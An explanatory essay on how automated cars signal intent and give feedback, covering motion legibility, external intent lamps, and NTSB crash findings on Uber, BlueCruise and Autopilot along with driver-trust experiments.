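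Liability is another reason to avoid instructions. A carmaker can't control other road users, so if its car tells someone to cross and another vehicle hits her, the carmaker may share responsibility. Dey and colleagues write that a technical report from the international standards body ISO, along with other guidance, had begun to advise against instructions. Even so, 29% of the designs they reviewed gave instructions.

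### The mathematics of legible motion

Some ways of stopping a car at a crossing make the stop obvious earlier than others. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) developed a mathematical account of this difference for robots that work alongside people. They call motion *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer it from the motion.

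Predictability and legibility can conflict, as experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand one of two side-by-side cups. A straight path is the most predictable, but early on it looks much like a straight path to the left-hand cup. If the arm swings out to the right first, it takes a longer route but shows its goal sooner.

In their model, the observer infers the goal by Bayes' rule. For each possible goal *G*,

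P(*G* | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | *G*) × P(*G*)

P(*G*) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved. To estimate P(path so far | *G*), the model assumes the robot is roughly efficient, so wasteful paths are less likely than efficient ones. Let *D* be the extra cost of the path so far if the goal is *G*. It equals the cost so far plus the lowest possible cost of finishing, minus the lowest possible cost of reaching *G* from the start. The probability of the path is proportional to e^(−*D*). If swinging out to the right has an extra cost of 0.2 for the right-hand cup and 1.5 for the left-hand cup, the path is e^1.3, or about 3.7, times as likely if the robot is reaching for the right-hand cup. An observer who began with even odds is now 79% sure that the right-hand cup is the goal.

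The legibility score is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal over the *T* seconds of the movement:

score = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time *t*) × (*T* − *t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ (*T* − *t*) d*t*

The weight *T* − *t* is largest at the start and falls to zero at the end, so a path scores higher the earlier the observer's inference is correct.

A car approaching a pedestrian has two possible goals, to yield or to drive on. Slowing down wastes time if the car is going to drive on, so it is good evidence that the car will yield. Keeping up speed is weaker evidence at first that the car will drive on, because it could still brake later. This evidence becomes stronger as the car gets closer and stopping would require harder braking.

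Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) is going to stop for a pedestrian at the kerb. If it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it needs *v*²/2*a* = 48 m to stop. It could also hold its speed until it is 24 m away and then brake at 4 m/s². Suppose the pedestrian puts the chance that the car will yield at 50% until it has slowed by 2 m/s, and at 90% after that. Measured from when the car is 48 m away, her estimate rises after 1 second if it brakes early and after 2.2 seconds if it brakes late. The score is her average estimate over the first four seconds, with earlier moments weighted more heavily. The weights total 8, of which 3.5 falls within the first second, so early braking scores (0.5 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 4.5) / 8 = 0.73 and late braking scores 0.58.

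A car can also exaggerate its motion too much. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) presents an algorithm that departs from the expected path to show the robot's goal, with a limit on how far it may depart. In studies with novice users, exaggeration within the limit made the motion significantly more legible, but going beyond it confused people and made them less confident that they knew what the robot intended. A car that stopped 30 m short of a crossing might cause the same confusion, since it could have broken down or be letting someone out. When Dragan and Srinivasa later combined the two papers, they still listed producing legible motion in real time, in complex situations, as a remaining challenge, which applies to cars because city streets are highly complex.

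### What a lamp would add at a crossing

The same car can illustrate how much a lamp might add to braking as a signal. The pedestrian walks at 1.2 m/s, so she needs 2.9 seconds to cross the 3.5 m lane. The table compares a car that starts braking at 2 m/s² when it is 48 m away with one that keeps a steady speed. "Apparent gap" is the time each car would take to reach her if it kept its current speed.

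| Time since braking starts | Yielding car | Its apparent gap | Car that drives on | Its apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 48 m away at 13.9 m/s | 3.5 s | 48 m away at 13.9 m/s | 3.5 s |
| 1 s | 35 m away at 11.9 m/s | 3.0 s | 34 m away at 13.9 m/s | 2.5 s |
| 2 s | 24 m away at 9.9 m/s | 2.5 s | 20 m away at 13.9 m/s | 1.5 s |
| 3 s | 16 m away at 7.9 m/s | 2.0 s | 7 m away at 13.9 m/s | 0.5 s |

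After one second, the two cars are only about a metre apart in position, and the yielding car has lost 14% of its speed. These are small differences to judge from 35 m away. The yielding car's apparent gap also keeps shrinking, although the car will never reach her. After one second it is barely longer than the 2.9 seconds she needs, and a moment later it is too short. She has to notice the braking itself, because if she judges only by how soon the car would arrive, she will conclude that she has missed her chance just as the car is yielding to her.

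An intent lamp that lights when braking starts would let her know at 0 seconds what she would otherwise have to work out from the car's speed. The time saved depends on what she would do without it. If she recognises the braking after one second, the lamp saves her at most one second, minus the time she takes to notice and understand it. If she always waits for a car to stop completely, it could save her nearly 7 seconds.

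The car can benefit too. Suppose she steps off after one second, because she has noticed either the lamp or the braking. When she reaches the other side of the lane, the car is still 9 m away and rolling at 6 m/s, so it can speed up again without stopping. If the car had braked late and she had waited to see it slow down, it would have been almost at a standstill by the time she had crossed. Early braking and a lamp can both prompt her to cross sooner, so a lamp adds less to a car that already brakes early.

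So the lamp's value depends largely on how early it lights up before the car visibly changes speed. Dey and colleagues found that none of the 70 designs specified this timing, or what would trigger the change from one signal to another. A designer could light the lamp two seconds before the car brakes, when it is still 76 m away. This would give the pedestrian more warning, but also leave more time for something to change and make the message false.

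Suppose the lamp lights and the car doesn't brake. If she steps off immediately, she leaves the lane about half a second before the car arrives. If she steps off after one second, she has walked 3 m when it arrives, and a car 1.8 m wide in the middle of the lane passes about 30 cm behind her. If she steps off after a second and a half, she is directly in front of it. Without the lamp, she would have seen a car approaching at a steady speed and a gap too short to cross, and would probably have stayed on the kerb.

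The car might still stop in time. Braking hard at 7 m/s², it needs about 14 m, and it is 27 m away when she steps off after a second and a half. A false signal from the lamp leads to a collision only if the emergency braking also fails, but one fault could cause both failures. For example, if the software loses track of her just after it lights the lamp, it won't brake for her.

A pedestrian could protect herself from a false signal by checking the car's lamp against its motion. Norman tells a story about a vervet monkey called Kitui, who gave a false leopard alarm to send a rival up a tree. Kitui then climbed down and walked across open ground towards his rival, still giving the alarm. The rival didn't see through the trick, but Norman thought a chimpanzee would have. A car that shows "yielding" without slowing down contradicts its signal in the same way, and a person is clever enough to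 notice.

Bayes' rule shows why she might go anyway. Suppose the lamp lights 99% of the time when the car yields and 1% of the time when it drives on. If she starts with even odds, seeing the lamp lit raises the odds of yielding to 99 to 1. A second later she sees no slowing. Suppose she would notice slowing 90% of the time in a car that yields, and would wrongly think she saw it 10% of the time in a car that drives on. Seeing no slowing is then nine times as likely if the car is driving on, which lowers the odds of yielding to 11 to 1 if the errors are independent. She can therefore be 92% sure that the car will stop when it won't.

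The pedestrian is relying too much on the lamp, although she has weighed the evidence correctly. A lamp that was often wrong would be less dangerous to her on this occasion, because she would have learned to ignore it. The figures are invented, but Norman and Bainbridge described the same problem in automation generally, where a good record leaves people unprepared for the rare failure. An error rate of one in a hundred would be far too high for a lamp that people use to decide when to step in front of cars.

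### Traffic as mutual adjustment

The crossing example treats the car as a sender that conveys its intention through the lamp or braking, and the pedestrian as a receiver who responds. Some researchers think this misdescribes traffic, because road users continually adjust to one another and often decide what to do only in the process.

In *The Trouble with Autopilots*, Brown and Laurier (2017) applied this approach to public videos of Tesla's Autopilot and Google's self-driving car, looking at how drivers communicate through the movement of their cars and interpret the movement of others. Vice's *Driving Is Social, Autonomous Cars Aren't, Argues Computer Scientist* describes Brown's point that driving cannot be reduced to formal rules such as stopping at a red light or merging when there is a gap. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown says that driving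 slowly or quickly to show one's intentions is a fundamental skill, and that computers struggle with this kind of social interaction.

Under Markkula and colleagues' definition, two road users interact only if the behaviour of both shows the influence of a possible conflict over the same piece of road. If a pedestrian waits for a car whose driver takes no notice of her, she has adapted to the driver but they haven't interacted. Whether there appears to be a conflict depends on who is judging. A driver who sees a pedestrian looking at a phone may think a conflict is obvious, while the pedestrian is unaware of it.

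In *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink criticise computer models of traffic on similar grounds. Most of these models leave out communication between drivers and assume that the modelled driver responds to the other driver without actively influencing them. When merging onto a highway, for example, a driver who moves towards a gap may persuade the driver behind to widen it, and a model that treats the gap as fixed leaves out this influence.

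Intent lamps face a serious difficulty because the car's intention to yield depends on the pedestrian's intention to cross. Suppose the lamp lights, but she hesitates and steps back to let the car go first, so the software stops braking. The message "I am going to yield" was true when the lamp lit and is now false, although neither of them has made a mistake. If she changes her mind again before the lamp goes out, she steps into the road relying on an outdated message. Braking has an advantage here because it is continuous. The car can slow a little, check whether she moves, and slow again, and its speed always shows how far it has committed to stopping.

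Norman does not fully take either side. He wrote about signals as announcements, but in the same chapter he insisted that announcing one's intentions isn't enough for cooperation. People also need to know whether others have understood the announcement and will abide by it. An automated car therefore has to watch how the pedestrian responds to its lamp as well as decide when to light it.

He also described a case in which a driver benefits from hiding what he has seen. When he drove in Mexico City, he avoided eye contact at traffic circles. Once other drivers knew that he had seen them, they drove on at full speed and left him to stop. If he seemed not to have noticed them, they had to avoid him. An automated car can't do this if everyone assumes that it detects them and will stop. Dey and colleagues mention predictions that pedestrians will take priority over such cars with impunity, and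 that the cars may wait a long time at busy crossings. A light that shows each pedestrian that the car has detected them could make this worse, because while it might reassure nervous pedestrians, it would also let impatient ones know that they can safely walk out.

Lamps may still be useful under the mutual-adjustment view. Brown and Laurier suggest ways to make an autopilot's actions more transparent to the car's own driver and to other drivers. Markkula and colleagues include external interfaces in their framework alongside waves and turn signals, and they think such displays may help when road users have to negotiate. They mainly cite studies in which people said they liked the displays, which is weak support for a claim about how people behave in traffic.

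A car's motion also can't signal intent until the car moves. A car waiting to turn left looks the same as one waiting to go straight, which is why cars have turn signals. A parked car about to pull out is just as hard to read, though with a human driver a pedestrian can at least see whether someone is at the wheel. In the review by Dey and colleagues, 29% of the designs had a signal for starting to drive, compared with 64% for yielding. The theory suggests designers may have these priorities backwards. A yielding car starts to show its intention as soon as it brakes, usually while it is still some distance away, but someone walking past the front bumper of a stationary car may have no time to react once it moves.

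## What crash investigations found about drivers' beliefs and the cars' feedback

The NTSB, which investigated the 747's dive over the Pacific, also investigates a small number of road crashes. Cars that steer themselves often record what their sensors detected, which alerts they gave and where the driver was looking. Investigators can align these records to within a fraction of a second and use them to check Norman's complaint about missing feedback against real failures.

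### Tempe, 2018: an alert with 0.2 seconds to go

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car with experimental software that did all the driving along a mapped route. The operator, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

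| Seconds before impact | Software | Alert to the operator | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected the woman | None | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classes her as a vehicle | None | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | None | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | None | Looking down |
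| 1.5 | Classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | None | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in the car's path and begins a one-second pause | None | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Ends the pause and plans to slow down gradually | Sound | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her movement and treated her as a new object, so it never detected that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

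Uber added the one-second pause to guard against false alarms when only very hard braking could avoid a collision. It relied on the operator to deal with a real emergency, but the car gave her no signal that the pause had begun. When the pause ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed the car gently and sounded the alert.

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Her account was streaming a television show, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Contributing factors included Uber's weak oversight of its operators and inadequate measures against complacency, the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's insufficient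 oversight of testing. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

An alert at the start of the pause would probably have made little difference, since the operator looked up at about that moment anyway. Feedback might have helped more during the preceding four seconds, when the software had not predicted a collision but kept changing its classification of something near the car's path. A human colleague might have remarked on that, as the first officer does in Norman's thought experiment. Until autumn 2017, Uber's test cars carried a second employee who followed the car's path on a laptop and noted unusual events, but Uber then gave both jobs to one person.

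Earlier in the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system gave a clear message that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car's automatic braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

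The factory warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, when the car was 50 metres away. How much it would have helped depends on how quickly a distracted person reacts. If the operator had taken 1.5 seconds to react and then braked as hard as the road allowed, the car would have hit the woman at about 13 mph. With a 2-second reaction time, it would have hit her at about 33 mph.

### The BlueCruise crashes, 2024: alerts about the driver's eyes

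The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs two fatal crashes from early 2024 in which Ford customers were using BlueCruise, the company's Level 2 system. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways while a camera on the steering column tracks their eyes. If a driver looks away from the road for five seconds, a message appears on the instrument panel, usually with a chime. If the driver keeps looking away, the alerts become more urgent and the car eventually brakes.

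On 24 February 2024, a Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 75 mph (120 km/h) on an interstate in San Antonio, Texas. It hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, and the Honda's driver died. It was night, but the road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds.

BlueCruise had alerted the Ford driver to look at the road 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash. He had been following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds, he looked at the centre screen for a total of four seconds and at the road for one, in three glances of at most 0.4 seconds each. Neither he nor the car braked, and he told the police that he saw "a black thing, and that's about all".

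He got no third alert because any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the five-second timer. During those last five seconds, the system rated him as attentive with medium to high confidence. A chime that stops when the driver glances up suggests a glance is enough, which makes the silence a misleading signifier. The European testing programme Euro NCAP, by contrast, requires a two-second look before the count of short glances restarts.

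At the second alert, the car was still about 270 metres from the Honda, which was far enough to stop. This driver therefore got feedback in time, but the alert was about his eyes rather than the road. Investigators could not determine whether the car's sensors had detected the Honda, because the module that should have stored that information saved nothing. They found that automatic emergency braking was switched on but did not activate.

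Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stopped cars on an interstate in Philadelphia. Both of their drivers died. One had apparently stopped to help the other. The Mach-E was doing 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Its driver had received one alert to look at the road, 26 seconds before the crash.

For the last five seconds before impact, the camera system recorded that the driver was looking ahead and rated her as attentive with high confidence. A still image from two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When NTSB investigators had a test driver take the same position and look at a phone there, the system consistently classified him as looking at the windshield.

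The Philadelphia car saved its sensor data. Two seconds before impact, it was tracking a moving vehicle, probably one that had just swerved around the stopped cars. It then detected nothing ahead until 0.4 seconds before impact, when the nearer stopped car was 15 metres away. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, and nobody knows whether the driver received it.

The software in Philadelphia had no hazard to report, unlike the software in Tempe, which had been tracking something for more than five seconds. Better reporting of what the car detected therefore could not have helped, as with the camera that misses a stationary lorry. The Philadelphia car could still have limited its speed or detected the phone.

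The NTSB determined that the probable cause of both crashes included the driver's failure to respond to a stationary vehicle because of distraction from over-reliance on the automation. In San Antonio, a contributing factor was that Ford's system could not detect and respond to the Honda. In Philadelphia, the probable cause also included alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and both the car's speed and Ford's decision to permit that speed contributed. The Philadelphia driver's estimated blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, around twice the legal standard of 0.08, so the crash is weak evidence about how better feedback would affect a sober driver.

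### What the BlueCruise drivers could have known

A driver could hardly guess how BlueCruise responds to stopped vehicles. Above 65 mph, its cruise control is designed not to slow down for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and unnecessary sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. Uber had given a similar reason for its one-second pause. Emergency braking remained available above 65 mph, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such systems to activate for a stationary car in conditions like these.

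The owner's manual tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times. It does not mention the 65 mph rule, and its warnings about emergency braking do not specifically cover stationary vehicles. A driver whose car has often slowed behind braking traffic could reasonably expect it to slow for a stopped car too. The system image left out a fact that would have corrected this mental model.

The NTSB doubts that more information would have been enough, because it considers relying on drivers to understand these limits ineffective. It also found that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either crash. The evidence for that finding is reasonable in San Antonio, where the driver had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and shown in conversation with Ford that he understood BlueCruise. In Philadelphia, investigators could not establish how well the driver knew the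 system. Even a driver who knows he is supposed to watch the road may not know that his car, traveling at 75 mph, may fail to respond to a stopped vehicle.

According to the NTSB, many uneventful trips teach drivers to trust the system and stop watching. There was no sign of mode confusion in the San Antonio crash. Earlier in the trip, the car twice switched from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed a message, and both times it detected the driver's hands on the wheel within two seconds.

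Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which is mostly about features that worked as designed. The NTSB asked Ford to make the camera system add up short glances and recognise when a driver is looking at a phone. It also wants automakers to design systems that keep drivers involved, such as shared steering. This is close to the collaboration Norman recommended in 2014.

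### Autopilot and the recall of December 2023

For years, Tesla's Autopilot, also a Level 2 system, judged drivers' attention mainly by the force of their hands on the steering wheel. That force is a poor indicator of where a driver is looking, and drivers often ignored the requirement to keep their hands on the wheel. According to the NTSB's BlueCruise report, in a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, the car had detected hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on.

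In March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot drove into a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. About six seconds before impact, the car began steering left, out of its lane and into the paved area in front of the barrier. It then lost track of the car it had been following and sped up from 62 to 71 mph. It gave no collision warning and did not brake. It detected no hands on the wheel during those six seconds, and its last hands-on alert had come more than 15 minutes earlier.

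The driver was playing a game on his phone, even though he had told people close to him that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier before. This suggests that a correct belief about a system's limits does not ensure vigilance. As in the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB attributed his distraction to over-reliance on the automation.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had been investigating Autopilot since 2021. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. According to the recall notice, Autopilot's controls might not be prominent or extensive enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, made automatic steering simpler to switch on and off, added attention checks, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed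 them.

NHTSA published its findings on Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. In 59 of the 109 crashes for which it had enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for a feature they could use so freely, and that this mismatch left a critical gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

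At the same time, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the new software had also crashed, and the agency's preliminary tests had raised concerns. Part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. These are good reasons to doubt the remedy, but crashes after the update do not show that it failed, because it could have prevented others. Estimating its effect would require crash rates from before and after the update.

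### Why nobody knows how often this happens

Reliable crash rates are hard to calculate for any Level 2 system. Since July 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which such a system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35. The difference in the number of crashes alone is unlikely to explain this gap, because many other manufacturers' cars have similar systems. According to the NTSB, more than half of the 2023 models from several major manufacturers, not including Tesla, could steer and control speed at the same time.

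Tesla learned of 83% of its reported incidents from data that its cars transmitted. Ford's data programmes were not designed to detect crashes. The company found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB investigators called. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes.

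It also lacks the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. In 2017, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report how many miles people drive with these systems on. The NTSB closed that recommendation in 2026 as not acceptably met. A large number of reports could therefore mean that a system is dangerous, that many people use it, or just that its cars transmit more crash data.

In every Level 2 crash that the NTSB had previously investigated, the probable cause included inattention that stemmed from over-reliance. However, the NTSB investigates only a few crashes, and it doesn't report on drives in which a chime made the driver look up in time. The cases show how over-reliance can kill people, but not how common it is or whether people who use these systems crash more than they would if they drove unaided.

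### What drivers infer from a name

After the Philadelphia crash, the driver told police that her car had been in "auto drive" mode, a name Ford does not use. She may have been speaking casually, or the phrase may reflect what she thought BlueCruise did.

Surveys give more systematic evidence. In a survey published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 2019, about 2,000 drivers were asked about five Level 2 systems by name, without being told who made them. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other systems, including General Motors' Super Cruise, which was designed for hands-free driving. Because respondents had little besides the name to go on, the survey is good evidence that "Autopilot" suggests more than the system could do. It does not show that owners, who have also read the car's screens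 and felt it drive, believe the same.

Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) asked owners whether they were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving. The NTSB reports that the share who were ranged from 12% to 52% across three manufacturers. Those who were more comfortable also reported doing more things other than driving. Super Cruise users had the highest share, ahead of Autopilot users. Letting drivers take their hands off the wheel, as Super Cruise does, may therefore influence their beliefs at least as much as a bold name like "Autopilot" does. Owners who already wanted to do other things may also have chosen the systems that made this easier.

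California treated the name as a matter of consumer protection, and its case did not have to establish that the name had caused any crash. In 2022 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding against the company and threatened to suspend its licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla objected that no customer had complained. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension.

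### The defence that drivers were warned

Manufacturers usually answer these criticisms by pointing to their instructions. Newsday reported that Ford says BlueCruise is not fully autonomous and checks that drivers pay attention. J3016 partly supports this argument because it still counts an inattentive person at Level 2 as the driver. Criminal law also holds the driver responsible. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and in March 2026 the case still had no trial date.

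The NTSB regards instructions and warnings as weak protection because actual use differs so much from what manuals prescribe. It cites a study of everyday driving by Mueller and colleagues (2025), in which drivers using a hands-required system received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, often enough that they are likely to treat it as routine.

Juries have disagreed about how much the warnings reduce Tesla's liability. In 2023, two California juries found for Tesla in cases involving Autopilot, one of them over a fatal crash. Tesla settled with the family of the Mountain View driver in April 2024, shortly before trial.

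In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver had Autopilot on and was reaching for a phone he had dropped when his car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed a young woman standing beside the SUV and seriously injured her boyfriend. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The driver admitted that he was at fault, but testified that he had expected the car to brake if something was in front of it. The jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to him and one-third to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

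## Experiments on what to tell drivers and passengers

Crash investigators can often establish where a driver was looking but seldom what the driver expected the car to do, whereas researchers can stage a hazard and then ask the driver. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 106 Volvo employees supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed on a test track. After half an hour, the researchers put an obstacle in its path. The car did not respond to the obstacle for 76 of the drivers, and 21 of them (28%) hit it even though they were looking towards it.

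### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

Each driver followed a lead car at up to 70 km/h while the automation kept its lane and distance almost perfectly. The lead car then swerved around either a full garbage bag or a stationary balloon car, leaving the driver about three seconds to act. The obstacle had also been briefly visible several seconds earlier, as the road came over a crest.

Victor and colleagues ran three experiments and added countermeasures as they went. The last one compared two kinds of reminder.

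| Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Supervise a car that can drive itself the whole way | None | The car braked by itself; 6 drivers steered away, only 1 of them before it braked |
| 16 | Two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's duties | Look at the road | 5 hit the obstacle |
| 30 | Half an hour of training, with a video of an obstacle the car would not detect | Look at the road | 7 hit the obstacle |
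| 30 | The same training | Look at the road and hold the wheel | 9 hit the obstacle |

The reminders worked as intended. Without them, 11 of 30 drivers looked away for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the balloon car appeared. Nobody in the group with the manual and reminders looked away for that long, but nearly a third of the group still hit the bag. Fifteen minutes earlier, the car had drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers had not corrected it.

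Most of the drivers who crashed after the training said they realised too late that they needed to act. Several said they had trusted the car. One had noticed it braking for the lead car throughout the drive and assumed it would brake for a direct obstacle too. That mental model was reasonable after 30 minutes of faultless driving, and it outweighed what the driver had learned in a classroom about a week earlier.

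These drivers looked at the obstacle but wrongly predicted what the car would do about it. Inattention was therefore not the whole problem, and getting drivers to look ahead and hold the wheel did not solve it. A chime that reminds drivers to watch the road cannot correct a wrong prediction about the car.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used video to time the reactions of the same 76 drivers. Each driver had rated, from 1 to 7, how far they trusted the car to handle the obstacle. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust. High-trust and low-trust drivers first showed surprise at almost the same moment, about 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle. But the typical low-trust driver began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching it, about 37 metres away, while the typical high-trust driver waited until 1.1 seconds, or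 21 metres. Whether drivers had to hold the wheel made no detectable difference to when they steered.

These results call for caution, partly because the drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit a garbage bag may cite trust as an excuse. Some of those who crashed said they hadn't noticed the obstacle until the lead car swerved, and about 70% of them had paid relatively little attention to the road during the preceding half hour, so attention still matters. Two drivers said they had deliberately done nothing, and some pointed out that hitting the target in a controlled test was probably not dangerous. Nobody drove the same route manually for comparison. The samples are also small. For the difference between nine crashes in 30 and seven in 30, a rough 95% interval is from 16 percentage points fewer crashes with the hands-on rule to 29 points more, so the rule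 could still have a useful benefit.

A driving-simulator experiment with other hazards, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, supports the same conclusion. Drivers made their first manoeuvre later with hands-off automation than when driving manually, and came closer to a collision. Automation did not generally delay their first glance at the hazards. First glances differed in only one event, and the researchers thought that difference was probably due to chance.

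### How long it takes to take over

*Takeover time* is usually the time between a Level 3 car's request for help and the driver's first steering or braking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers took longer on average if they were holding a device or doing something that took their eyes off the road. They were quicker in urgent situations, and when the request included a sound or vibration rather than only a visual message. When the average was longer, times also tended to vary more between drivers, so a car that allows just enough time for the average driver will give many others too little.

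Drivers on Victor and colleagues' test track received no request to take over and had to recognise the need themselves. The lead car began to swerve about 3.5 seconds before the obstacle. The typical low-trust driver steered 1.6 seconds after the swerve began, and the typical high-trust driver steered after 2.4 seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues expected an explicit warning to shorten both times, but they didn't test one.

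These times are much shorter than the ten seconds Norman says a driver needs to notice an anomaly and work out what is happening. The figures are compatible because takeover time ends at the driver's first action, even if the driver doesn't yet understand the situation. A driver can take the wheel within two seconds and still steer into a car in the next lane.

### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

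Norman called for feedback but didn't specify which words a car should use. In the best-known experiment on that question, reported in *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 Stanford students drove a 12-kilometre simulated course in a car that braked automatically for sudden hazards such as a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, one group heard how the car was acting ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both, and a control group heard nothing.

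Students who heard only "Car is braking" drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average. Those who heard both messages drove best, with an average of 1.1 times, but felt the most anxious and annoyed. Koo and colleagues concluded that drivers need both messages in critical situations, and that the reason alone may be best otherwise. They suggested that "Car is braking" makes drivers feel that the car is responsible, so they become passive and neglect even the steering.

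The finding about driving is fragile. Koo and colleagues compared the groups on six measures, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, and only the road-edge count differed. The reported test statistic corresponds to a probability of about 0.011 that a difference that large would arise by chance, but a standard correction for six measures would require about 0.008 or less. The students also did all the steering, so the experiment provides little evidence about drivers supervising a car that steers.

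*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues, 2025) also supports the idea that people want reasons. It found that people explain what an automated car does by what it is trying to achieve. "Obstacle ahead" gives them that purpose directly. But an explanation that feels natural won't necessarily make anyone drive better.

In a simulator study at the University of Michigan, explanations increased trust only if the car gave them before it acted. Lionel Robert, who led the study, says in DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing* that explanations after the fact "don't seem to do much". A car can give advance messages only about actions it has planned. Koo and colleagues call these messages "feedforward", to distinguish them from feedback on something that has already happened.

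### Displays of the software's confidence

A car could instead show how reliable its software is at the moment. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) summarises two experiments from 2013 that tried this. Beller and colleagues showed drivers a simple humanlike symbol when the automation was uncertain, which increased their awareness of the situation and their trust. Helldin and colleagues used abstract bars, and drivers who saw them took control sooner but trusted the automation less than drivers who didn't.

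These results conflict only if higher trust is always better. Safety depends on *calibrated* trust, meaning that people rely on the car when it can handle a situation and step in when it can't. Suppose a car meets 100 situations and can handle 90 of them. With one display, drivers rely on it in all 90 and in nine of the ten it can't handle. With another, they rely on it in 80 of the 90 and in two of the ten. The first display produces more trust, with drivers relying on the car in 99 situations rather than 82. With the second, drivers step in unnecessarily ten times, but they rely on the car in seven fewer situations that it can't handle.

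Researchers can't distinguish these displays by a single trust score, so Helldin and colleagues' finding that drivers took over sooner is more informative than the fall in trust. The best test would measure how drivers respond both when the automation is about to fail and when it isn't.

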